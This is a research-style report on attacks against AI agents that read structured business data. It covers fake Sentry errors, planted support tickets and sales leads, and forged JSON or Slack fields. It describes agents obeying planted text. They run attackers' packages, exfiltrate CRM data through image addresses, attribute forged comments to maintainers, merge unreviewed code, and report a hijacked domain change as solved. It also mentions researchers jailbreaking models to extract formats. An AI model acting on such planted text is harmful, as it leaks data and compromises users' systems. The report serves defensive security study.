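# Attacks on AI agents that read structured data and act in applications and developer tools

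## What do these agents read, and who else can write to it?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to read data, call tools and act on the results. Companies now connect agents to support tickets, customer records, calendars, error logs and code repositories, and the agents usually work with the permissions of the employee who started them. Much of the text in those systems comes from outside the company. Customers write tickets, strangers comment on public code projects, and anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it. An attacker who expects an agent to read such text can include instructions meant to steer what the agent does next. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

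### One request through the loop

Suppose a support worker asks an agent to look through the new tickets and answer the easy ones. Before she types anything, the agent context (all the text the model sees at a given step) already contains the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. The program adds her request and sends the whole context to the model.

The model can use the ticket system only by producing a tool call, a short structured request that names a function, here one that lists tickets, and supplies the arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The program around the model runs the function, appends the output to the agent context and sends the longer context back to the model. The model may then request another tool, to open one ticket or to send a reply. This repeats until the model produces a closing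 message instead of a tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a ticket the agent fetched at the second step is still in its context at the tenth, when the model produces the call that sends an email. The ticket stays there until the conversation grows too long and the program condenses it.

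Codex also gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's interface returns tool output in a labelled block inside a message with the user role. Developers train models to respect such labels, but Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that nothing enforces a boundary inside the agent context. The worker's request and the customer's complaint reach the model as parts of one text, and the model has to rely on its training to tell them apart.

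### Tools from elsewhere

Developers once had to write a separate connector for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common standard to replace these. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whoever holds the data runs a program called an MCP server, and the agent's application connects to that server to use the tools it offers. According to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025), by December 2025 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 97 million times a month and 10,000 servers were active. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP.

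The application and the server communicate mainly through two exchanges. First, the application asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. Later, the application sends a tool call and the server returns a result. The operator of the server therefore controls text that enters the agent context both before the model picks a tool and after the tool runs.

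The July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), contains some protections. Applications must treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The application and its user decide which servers to trust. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

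A single MCP server can give an agent broad access. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers one with tools that run database queries, read logs and deploy code. Supabase recommends a read-only setting, which blocks changes to the database and switches off deployment but still lets the agent read the stored data. The agent's own safeguards may not help here either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, covers only the built-in command-line tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

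### Who fills in a support ticket

Most of what these tools return is structured data, meaning data in named fields. A support ticket is a good specimen because several parties fill it in. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, publishes a sample ticket about a burning printer. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Value in the sample | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| id | 35436 | Zendesk's system assigns it |
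| created_at | 20 July 2009, 22:55 | Zendesk's system records it |
| subject | "Help, my printer is on fire!" | Normally the customer |
| description | "The fire is very colorful." | Normally the customer |
| requester_id | 20978392 | The system holds the number; the customer may have chosen the name behind it |
| assignee_id | 235323 | Staff; customers cannot change it |
| priority | high | Staff can set it |
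| status | open | Staff can set it; some customers can mark their own request as solved |
| tags | enterprise, other_tag | Staff can set them |
| custom_fields | "745", "yes" | Staff, or the customer where the company puts the field on its request form |
| satisfaction_rating | good, "Great support!" | The customer, after the fact |

Zendesk marks a ticket's description as read-only, which could mislead developers. The label means that connected software cannot edit the field, but the field holds the ticket's first comment, which is usually whatever the customer typed. The satisfaction rating is also read-only and includes a free-text remark. If a ticket arrives without a subject, Zendesk copies the first comment into the subject field when staff first update the ticket in their workspace.

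Help desks have fairly loose controls on who can write to them, and they have to. According to Zendesk's *Creating and managing requests*, an administrator can allow anonymous requests, for which the sender supplies "a real or arbitrary name". Zendesk holds anonymous requests from the web form until the sender confirms an email address, but it does not apply this check to tickets that arrive by email. An attacker therefore often needs only the support address, not an account or a stolen password. Companies can also let customers see and edit more fields on the request form, using a setting described in Zendesk's *Ticket Fields*.

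None of this is a flaw in ordinary software, because a program that wants a ticket's status reads the status field, and nothing a customer types into the description can change it. A language model, however, reads the record as text and has to infer from field names, quotation marks and brackets where one value ends and the next begins. Even when an MCP server returns a structured result, the specification recommends also sending the same data as plain text so that older applications can use it.

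Choi and colleagues treat some parts of a record as trusted and others as untrusted. In an email, they trust the message's identifier and the sender field because the mail service generates them. They also trust the field names, which come from the tool. They treat the subject and body as untrusted because the sender can put anything there. Comments on GitHub, the site where developers share and discuss code, divide in much the same way, since the site supplies the author's name and role but the author writes the comment.

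### Two kinds of injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker steers an agent through content that it reads while working for someone else. In instruction injection, the model mistakes planted text for an instruction, as when a ticket contains a request for confidential records and the agent fetches them. In agent data injection, the model mistakes planted text for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author, and continues the user's task relying on that false information.

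Choi and colleagues put the difference in a compact notation. Write I for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. Instruction injection succeeds when the model's output is nearly what it would have been if A had stood among the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection succeeds when the output is nearly what it would have been if A had stood among the trusted data:

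LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The left-hand sides are identical, and the only difference is whether the model mistakes the text for instructions or for trusted data. A defence that protects the instructions may do nothing to protect the trusted data.

Until early 2023, researchers had mostly studied people who typed manipulative prompts into a chatbot themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks in which the prompt comes from someone other than the user. It compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code. An attacker could leave text on a web page for a search assistant to find, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The paper listed possible results including data theft, fraud, lasting compromise of an assistant's memory, and worms that spread through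 emails between assistants.

The researchers demonstrated some of these attacks and predicted others. They steered Microsoft's Bing Chat using web page text that the user could not see, and they attacked code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Their evidence was qualitative examples on the models of that time. Their account of where attacks would come from has held up well.

### What the attacker can touch

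Nearly all research on these attacks shares one threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker's powers. The attacker can write to something the agent will later read but cannot change the agent, its instructions or the user's request, and the tools work as their makers intended. Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the format of the data the agent receives, and argue that attackers can find this out in practice.

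Two staged tests from 2025 fit the pattern closely. In one, the firm General Analysis planted text in a support ticket stored in a Supabase database. According to the software developer Willison (2025), a developer's agent that read the ticket could then copy secret access tokens from a private table into the ticket thread, where the attacker could see them. Willison adds that Supabase's documentation already recommended the read-only setting, which would have blocked the copying. In the other, the security firm Cato Networks filed a malicious ticket with a company that used Atlassian's MCP server. An employee's agent handled the ticket with internal permissions, and internal data ended up in it. Willison calls this a case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside.

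Tool poisoning departs from the threat model because the attacker supplies the tool. Someone who runs a malicious MCP server, or tampers with a legitimate one, can hide instructions in a tool's description or output, and the description enters the agent's context before the agent reads any tickets. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists the "supply-chain actor" separately from the "environment" in which agents find planted text. The two need different precautions, since checking where a tool came from doesn't stop a legitimate tool from delivering a ticket that contains malicious instructions. Chu ranks the environment as the agent's least trusted source but observes that most agents treat its output as authoritative.

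Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, distinguish indirect prompt injection from several such failures. An agent may email the wrong person because the model made up a tool argument, break a rule the user took for granted in order to reach a target, or lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting" when the program condenses a long conversation. In a 2024 test that they cite, even the safest agent made tool-related errors 23.9% of the time. Users who ask an agent to do harm are a separate category.

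A misdirected email looks the same from the outside whether the model made a mistake or planted text caused it. Li and colleagues classify such cases by root cause, and this report does the same. It counts a case as one of the attacks it covers if text that an outsider placed in the agent's context, or a tool that an outsider supplied, changed what the agent did.

The table sorts the attacks by these points. The classes overlap because data theft and machine takeover are usually the last stage of an attack that began as an injection.

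| Attack class | Where the planted text enters | What the attack makes the agent do | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection through business records | Tickets, emails, customer records, calendar entries | Carry out the attacker's task with the user's permissions | The company that runs the agent, and its customers |
| Agent data injection | A free-text field, in text that imitates a trusted field or a tool's output | Continue the user's task on forged facts, for example buy the wrong product | The user who gave the task |
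| Tool poisoning | A tool's description or output | Misuse the other tools it has | Anyone who connects the tool |
| Data theft through ordinary tool calls | Any of the above | Put private data into a reply, a record or a web address that the attacker can read | The people and companies the data concerns |
| Takeover of a developer's machine | Repository files, issue comments, error logs | Run the attacker's command | The developer and the employer |
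| Takeover of a build pipeline (the automated jobs that test and release software) | Issues and proposed code changes | Merge or release altered code, or give up the pipeline's passwords | The project and everyone who installs its software |
| Persistence and spread | An agent's memory, or messages that other agents read | Store the planted text or pass it on | The same user later, and other users |

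## How does text in a business record become a command?

In General Analysis's 2025 Supabase demonstration, a developer gives a routine task to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent: list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the company's database through Supabase's MCP server, using an account called service_role. This account ignores row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user can see. The agent therefore has access to the whole database, even though each customer can see only their own tickets.

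Willison recounts that the planted ticket contained a note addressed to the agent by name, with instructions to copy the secret tokens into the thread. Cursor could do this using only ordinary database queries that its account was allowed to run.

Supabase replied on its blog in September. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes an initial urge to dispute the test's set-up, but accepts it as realistic because many people who build software by prompting an agent work directly on the live database and keep no separate copy for testing. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It also pointed out that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which is true but doesn't help much here, since those rules did not restrict the privileged account used in the test.

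Supabase's server already wrapped query results in a warning not to follow any commands inside them, and its engineers tested the warning on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to injections. They also experimented with using language models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data. It also recommends approving every tool call by hand, though it warns that people get tired of doing so.

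### A fake error report

The Supabase attacker could read what came back in the ticket. In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security published an attack, which it called "agentjacking", that uses a channel outsiders can write to but cannot read.

The channel belongs to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report, called an event, which developers can look through later. Every visitor's browser must be able to send events, so the page's code contains a key called the Data Source Name, or DSN. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it lets people send events but not read them.

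According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), an attacker first finds the key in a website's source code or through a search engine that indexes internet systems. The attacker then uses it to send Sentry a fake error. Sentry accepts whatever the sender puts in the error, so this step requires no break-in or stolen password.

The attacker's work is mostly formatting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker writes Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, into the error message and the names of the extra data fields that accompany it. Sentry's MCP server passes the message and fields to the agent as text. The attacker's text looks just like Sentry's own template and includes a "Resolution" section that recommends running a certain command.

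The attack takes effect only when a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the list through the MCP server, finds the fake error among the real ones, and runs the command as the recommended fix. The command downloads and starts a package the attacker has published on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The package runs with the developer's rights, so it can access cloud and GitHub access keys, the developer's git credentials and the addresses of private repositories.

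Tenet's attack is instruction injection, since the agent carries out the attacker's command. But while the Supabase note openly gave the agent orders, the Sentry text is disguised as advice from a tool that the developer chose. Error reports are meant to influence what a developer does next, and an agent that ignored their content couldn't fix errors. This may partly explain why, as The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports, the agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

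### What Tenet measured

The best-known figure is an 85% attack success rate in controlled tests. The Next Web lists Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Cursor and Codex among the agents that Tenet hijacked, and reports the 85% rate without breaking it down by agent. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) attributes the rate to Claude Code alone. If that is right, there is no comparable figure for the other two. Either way, the rate applies only after a developer has asked the agent to deal with the planted error. It does not measure how often developers do that, which depends on how many of them have connected an agent to Sentry.

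Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, 71 of them among the million most popular websites. According to Callahan, it found them from public information, without touching their systems. An organisation counts as exposed if a stranger could send it a fake error. The key does not show whether anyone there reads Sentry through an agent. Since Sentry intends these keys to be public, most companies that use it on a public website would presumably qualify, and the count may mainly reflect how far Tenet searched.

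The strongest part of the evidence is that more than 100 agents acted on the injected errors, apparently while working for other people in their usual surroundings. Infosecurity Magazine describes "real-world targets", and Hackread's *Agentjacking* says that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's validation code, a test program that let the researchers confirm the command had run. Tenet's phrase "controlled testing" seems to refer to its control over this code. One of the agents belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion, according to TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's Barak Sternberg.

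The 2,388 figure counts places where an attacker could plant an error, and an outsider cannot know in how many of them a developer later asked an agent about it, so dividing 100 by 2,388 does not give a success rate. The live results show that agents in ordinary use will run a stranger's command from an error log, at both large and small firms. When CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* covered the research, it was unclear whether anyone had done this with criminal intent.

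All these figures come from Tenet, which has an interest in the matter. Its post concludes that companies can now catch the attack only while the agent is running, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* notes that Tenet has released a tool, Agent-JackStop, to reduce the risk. Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. Sentry added a filter for one string but declined to fix the root cause.

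### A sales lead that waits

A fake error is fairly short-lived because developers try to clear their error lists, but sales records can stay in a database for years. On 24 September 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack it named SalesBleed, which uses these records. The attack targeted Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce customers build and run AI agents. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store records of their customers, contacts and deals.

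Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature, turns what a visitor enters in a "contact our sales team" form on a company's website into a lead, the record of a possible customer. Zenity submitted a lead with instructions hidden in it. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker didn't have to log in to the target's Salesforce system and the victim didn't have to click anything.

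The lead then sat in the database like any other. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, stresses that it could lie there unnoticed for a long time, until an employee asked Agentforce to process a recent lead. The agent then read the planted text as part of its task. The text stayed in the table afterwards, so if the model ignored the instructions the first time, it might still follow them on a later request about the same lead.

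The planted command could use the agent's normal permissions. In Zenity's research environment, according to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the part of Agentforce that handles general CRM questions could read the Accounts table as well as the Leads table, even though an employee who wants a summary of one new lead doesn't need account data. Zenity planted text requesting company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, including contacts.

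Getting the data out was harder, because the attacker can fill in the form but cannot see the records. Salesforce also has a control called Trusted URLs, which is meant to remove links and images that point to unapproved domains. Zenity found that this control mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so the agent could put the stolen values into an image's address and include that image in its answer to the employee.

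Browsers load images automatically, and before a browser can load one it has to look up the domain name in the image's address. The lookup goes to the server responsible for that domain, which may belong to the attacker. If part of the name consists of a customer's name and the size of a deal, the lookup alone delivers them to that server, even if the image doesn't exist. Antipov reports that Agentforce could display a message that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone out, so the employee could think the security controls had worked.

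Zenity found a second way for data to leave automatically, through link previews in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Separately, it found that Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking the employee to confirm, and that the reply did not clearly show who had triggered it. A planted lead could therefore make the agent post a phishing message to colleagues. The message would come from their company's own assistant, in a channel where they expect to find only coworkers.

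Zenity reported all this to Salesforce on 1 June. It confirmed the Trusted URLs fix on 19 August (Poireault dates the fix to 18 August), the labelling of Slack messages on 20 August, and the last fix on 21 September. Agentforce now asks the user to confirm risky Slack actions by default. 三村 found no public sign that anyone had used the attack in the real world, and the published chain no longer works.

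The Hacker News (2025) described ForcedLeak, an earlier attack in which the security firm Noma Security planted instructions through the same Web-to-Lead form and extracted CRM data. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Salesforce responded by restricting the addresses to which its agents could send output, and SalesBleed got around that kind of restriction a year later. Between the two attacks, in April 2026, Capsule Security steered both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), and both companies issued patches. 三村 notes that Trusted URLs adds a layer of defence but does not prevent the injection itself. Salesforce can block each output route as researchers report it, but it has to keep the form open to strangers because the form is meant for them.

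### Channels built for strangers to write to

Anyone can submit data through a public Sentry key or a sales form, but only the company's staff can read it. This was a sensible arrangement for a long time, because a prankster who filled the error list with junk or invented a customer caused only a few hours of cleanup. TechSpective points out that Sentry's public key gives attackers a way in once an agent reads the submitted errors. The key and the form have not changed, but companies have connected them to agents that can run commands and query other tables, so the old judgement that these channels were harmless no longer applies.

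In return for this easy access, the attacker can't choose when the instructions take effect. He has to wait for an employee to ask for something that brings the record into the agent's context, so he targets requests that people make all the time. In Zenity's earlier demonstration against Salesforce's Einstein assistant, harmless-looking customer cases carried instructions that took effect when a sales representative asked "What are my latest cases?". The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that the attack rerouted customer contacts through domains the attacker controlled. Tenet points out that an attacker can also send one fake error to thousands of projects at once, so the attack can succeed even if only a few developers ever ask about it.

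In August 2026 Tenet extended its work to other monitoring services under the name "ghostjacking" and presented the results at the DEF CON security conference, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Datadog, which monitors websites and servers, also has a key for use in public web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. An attacker can use one to plant a fake urgent alert, which an agent reads when an engineer asks it to check for errors. Tenet also got planted text past a second model, Sentry's own assistant Seer, which presented the fake fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent then trusted it.

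Tenet's researchers argue that these are a single flaw, which appears wherever an AI "reads outside data it trusts" and can also act on it. The cases support this argument, which applies equally well to support tickets and sales leads. The researchers' claim that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable is much weaker. It seems to be based on customer numbers, since 42% of these companies use Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and 48% use Datadog. A company can use either service without having an agent that reads the logs and has the power to act on them.

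### Why filters for malicious code miss it

Security software mostly looks for things that are harmful in themselves, such as known malware, a malformed request that would crash a server, or a login from the wrong place, so it tends to miss planted records. The fake error is a valid event sent with a valid key, and its harmful part is a few lines of formatted English in a field meant for text. A scanner that checks the database for hostile code finds nothing the database would run. The text becomes a command only when a model reads it, and by then it is in the agent's context, which ordinary scanners do not check.

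The later steps look normal too. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account, and installs a package from a registry that developers use every day. According to The Next Web, the attack got past firewalls, private networks, access controls and the software that monitors laptops for suspicious behaviour, because every step was authorised. The agent in SalesBleed also had permission to make its queries.

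Tenet's evidence is less conclusive on the last step. Its package was a test program, so it may have done little that the security software would flag. An attacker's package that searched the laptop for passwords and sent them abroad would behave more like known malware, and some products might catch it then, though the attacker's code would already be running.

Companies can also filter the text itself, but matching specific wording is unreliable. Sentry's filter blocks one string, so an attacker can get around it by writing a different sentence. Supabase's experiments with language models as filters ran into a different problem, because the filter is the same kind of model as the agent and has to judge text whose meaning depends on the reader. For example, a real error report may well contain a command that a developer should run.

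In Tenet's test on Cloudflare, the attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall recognises as malicious and blocks. The firewall also copies the request word for word into its log, including the attacker's instructions. Later, an analyst asks a coding agent to review the blocked requests. The agent treats the planted text as a genuine finding, changes the company's domain settings so that web traffic and email go to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved. The attack worked against Claude Code in nine out of ten attempts, on the set-up that Cloudflare recommends.

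## Can an attacker forge the fields an agent trusts?

The fake Sentry error worked partly because it copied Sentry's own template, so the attacker's advice looked like Sentry's. Agent data injection takes this disguise further by imitating data the service itself normally supplies, such as a sender's name or the number of a button on a web page. The planted text need not give the agent any instructions. The agent keeps working on the user's task but gets it wrong because it relies on a false fact.

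Choi and colleagues from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft described the attack in July 2026. They built working versions against products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Why fake punctuation works

Structured data uses delimiters, which are marks that show where one piece ends and the next begins. In JSON, the format in which many tools return their results, quotation marks enclose names and text, and braces enclose each record. In an agent's context, delimiters separate fields, records, and each tool call and its result from the next.

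An ordinary program reads delimiters by fixed rules. If a customer types a quotation mark into a message, the tool that packs the message into JSON escapes the mark by putting a backslash in front of it, and any program that later reads the JSON treats it as part of the message. A language model infers where the boundaries lie, so an attacker's passage that resembles the start of a new record may pass for one even if every quotation mark in it is escaped. Choi and colleagues call this technique probabilistic delimiter injection.

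SQL injection, a much older attack on websites, also depends on delimiters. A careless site pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command. The visitor can end the text early by typing the exact quotation mark the database expects, and the database then runs the rest as part of the command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by passing the text separately, so the database never runs it as part of the command.

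David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent. A model handles everything in its context the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The article is about planted instructions, but its argument seems to apply equally to planted data. The attacker also has more freedom than in SQL injection, because the marks don't have to be exactly right.

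### An email inside an email

Suppose a user asks her agent what her manager, Alice, has written today. The mail tool returns a list of records, each with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The list holds one email, from a stranger. Its body starts with a greeting, then imitates the punctuation that would close the record, and continues with what looks like the start of another record, with Alice's name in the sender field.

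| | What the mail tool returned | What the model may read |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | One | Two |
| First email | From the stranger; the body holds the greeting and the imitation record | From the stranger; the body holds only the greeting |
| Second email | None | From Alice, with a message the stranger wrote |

In the two injection formulas, the stranger's text is A, and it sits inside U, the untrusted data, which here is the email's subject and body. If the stranger had told the agent to forward the user's mail and the agent had obeyed, that would be instruction injection, because the agent would be treating A as part of I, the instructions, as if the user had typed it. In agent data injection, the agent treats A as part of T, the trusted data, as if the mail service had recorded an email from Alice.

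Choi and colleagues got ChatGPT and Claude, with email tools attached, to name a forged sender when the user asked who had sent a message. They also tested Slack, where an ordinary workspace member posted a message containing an imitation of a second message from the channel's administrator. When asked to summarise the channel, Claude Code attributed the planted content to the administrator.

In the email case, escaping at least lets a reader who follows the rules of JSON see that there is only one email. The Slack tool only puts a heading with the author's name above each message, and anyone in the workspace can type a similar heading. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that if the same text could have come from two origins, nothing in the text can identify the real one, and anyone able to write that text receives whatever extra trust the model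 gives to the better source. A tool could attach a tag computed with a secret key, but something outside the model would have to check it.

### A button, a maintainer and a code review

The first demonstration targeted agents that browse the web. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains that most of these agents view a page through an annotated outline that gives each button and text box an identifier. The agent's software keeps a separate list linking each identifier to the real element on the page. To click an element, the model names its identifier, and the software looks up the element and clicks it.

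On a test shopping site, Choi and colleagues posted a product review that imitated an outline entry for a "Read More" button. They gave this fake button the identifier of the real one-click purchase button, and asked Claude in Chrome to summarise the reviews. When the model tried to click "Read More" to see the rest of a review, the software clicked "Buy Now" instead.

The attacker can work out the identifier in advance because the software numbers the elements in order, and he doesn't change the page or the agent's list. The attack also worked on Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, but it failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers.

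The second demonstration concerned coding agents and GitHub. Developers who hit an error often find others discussing it in a project's issue comments, which any GitHub user can write. A careful developer might therefore tell the agent to apply only the maintainer's suggested fix. In an ordinary run this works, because the tool reports each comment's author and role, and the agent refuses a command from someone unknown.

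The attacker's comment contains an imitation of a second comment, with a username and a maintainer's label, which recommends installing a certain package. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed this advice to the maintainer and went to install the package, which could contain any code the attacker chose. The forgery worked whether the agent fetched comments as JSON, through GitHub's command-line program or its MCP server, or as plain text through the command-line program. In plain text, it required only bold type and line breaks. The attacker exploits the developer's precaution of trusting only the maintainer, since forging the label would gain him nothing if the agent ignored it.

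In the third demonstration, the attacker forged part of the agent's history. A developer asked a coding agent to look at a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and to merge it if it looked good. An agent normally reads the description first and then makes a second tool call to fetch the code. The attacker put a fake copy of that second call and its result in the description. The fake result showed a harmless improvement to a login page, but the real change added a script to that page.

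Claude Code treated the code review as already done, concluded that the change looked good, and moved to merge it without fetching the code. The same attack worked on Codex and Gemini CLI. This may be the most flexible of the three attacks, because an attacker who can fake a tool call can fake any fact that a tool might report, including the result of a security check.

### What the user saw before approving

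Claude in Chrome and the three coding agents ask for permission before taking such steps. Claude in Chrome's request named only the site, not the button it was about to click. The coding agents showed the command they were about to run. Claude Code's request to install the package included a note that the maintainer had suggested it, and its request to merge read "Merge PR #6".

These messages didn't help because they reflected the model's false picture of the situation or left out the detail that mattered. Approval prompts probably work better against instruction injection, where the agent suddenly tries to do something unrelated to the task, such as emailing files to a stranger. Here the user had asked for a fix, and the agent proposed installing one. Choi and colleagues note that a developer could catch the fake review by checking the pull request outside the agent, but this would defeat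 the purpose of having an agent review it.

In some of these cases, the software may be able to show users a better message. The browser agent's list still linked the identifier to the real "Buy Now" button, so the software could have displayed that name instead of relying on the model. GitHub also records the real author of every comment. An approval prompt built from these records would not depend on the model reading the page correctly, though users who approve dozens of prompts a day might still overlook the information.

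### How attackers learn the format, and what vendors answered

The forgery has to resemble the format in which the agent receives data. If the agent or tool runs on the user's machine, an attacker can easily learn the format by installing the same software and reading its code or watching its output. The formats for tool calls and for email in ChatGPT and Claude are harder to discover because the companies assemble them on their own servers. The researchers obtained these by jailbreaking the models, which means using prompts that get around their restrictions, until the models revealed the formats.

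Choi told The Hacker News (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026) that this worked against GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort required varied. A company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever model is easiest to break.

The team reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing. Choi said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed the attack is valid, but none had told the team of a shipped or planned fix. Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack in the wild.

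### The benchmark

The demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but they don't give a success rate. To measure one, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark of 157 test cases, 112 using JSON and 45 using web page outlines. The JSON cases cover calendar events, cloud storage files, emails, GitHub issues and comments, and reviews of academic papers. Most of the JSON data came from real Google and GitHub services, with personal details removed. The researchers wrote the paper reviews and web pages themselves.

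Each case puts a simple question to a model, such as who wrote the first comment, how many events a calendar holds, or which identifier belongs to the "Submit" button. An attack succeeds if the answer contains the attacker's false value. The researchers tested six models with no added defences:

| Model | Correct answers on JSON without an attack | Attack success rate on JSON | Attack success rate on web pages |
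|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON rates differ by at most 12 points, between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A larger model was not always safer, since the attack succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-5-mini. The web rates vary much more, but they are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attacks per model. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then be four successful attacks. The attacker also had an advantage on web pages that it lacked with JSON, because real browsing agents don't escape the delimiters in their outlines and the researchers could plant genuine ones.

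They also tested different fake marks on GPT-5.2. In JSON attacks, escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time, curly quotation marks 43.3% and dollar signs 38.8%, even though a dollar sign has no role in JSON's structure. Using the exact marks mattered more on web pages, where the real marks always worked and the substitutes succeeded 20.0% to 53.3% of the time.

The forgery's layout mattered more than its punctuation, at least for JSON. A complete fake record, with all the fields a reader would expect, succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts across the six models. Loose fake fields that did not form a valid record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0%. This fits the idea that the model's response depends on whether the text looks like a record, and it explains why an attacker would bother to learn the exact format.

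A second test used full agents in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an office with email, chat, banking and travel booking. With GPT-5.2 running the agent, 49.1% of 108 forged-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 planted instructions. Most of the defences the researchers added still let through 22% to 50% of the forgeries.

The gap is large, but the comparison is not entirely even. The planted instructions came with the public benchmark, so model makers have had time to train against that kind of attack, while the researchers wrote the forgeries themselves for a format they knew. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the forgeries are new, and it could shrink once developers train models on forged records.

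### Do newer models still fall for it?

The newest model in those tests dates from December 2025, and the makers have released several generations since. There is little direct evidence of how well agent data injection works on the later models. In *Agent Data Injection*, a short post about the shopping demonstration, Choi reports that the click attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gives no success rate.

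*On Task, Off Track*, a related study from October 2026, suggests that the problem persists. Attacks that pushed a model towards a wrong result close to the user's own task succeeded much more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal. On AgentDojo, the first-attempt success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol were 0.8% for the fixed attacks and 13.7% for the nearby ones. Against Claude Opus 5, they were 0.7% and 3.4%. The nearby attacks didn't necessarily forge any fields, but as with agent data injection, the agent seems to be doing what the user asked.

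*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied forged boundaries. In the attack, text inside a tool's result imitates the end of that result followed by a new user message. In the notation above, the model mistakes A for part of I, so this is instruction injection, but it exploits the same loose reading of structure. The paper measured how often a model carried out a harmful task when the real user asked for it and when the forged user did.

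GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 complied with the forged user nearly as often as with the real one when the quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, as a careful JSON tool would do. GPT-5.4 complied with the real user 57.5% of the time and the forged one 47.5%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 32.7% for the real user and 27.3% for the forged one. However, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 when the tool returned its data in YAML, another common data format.

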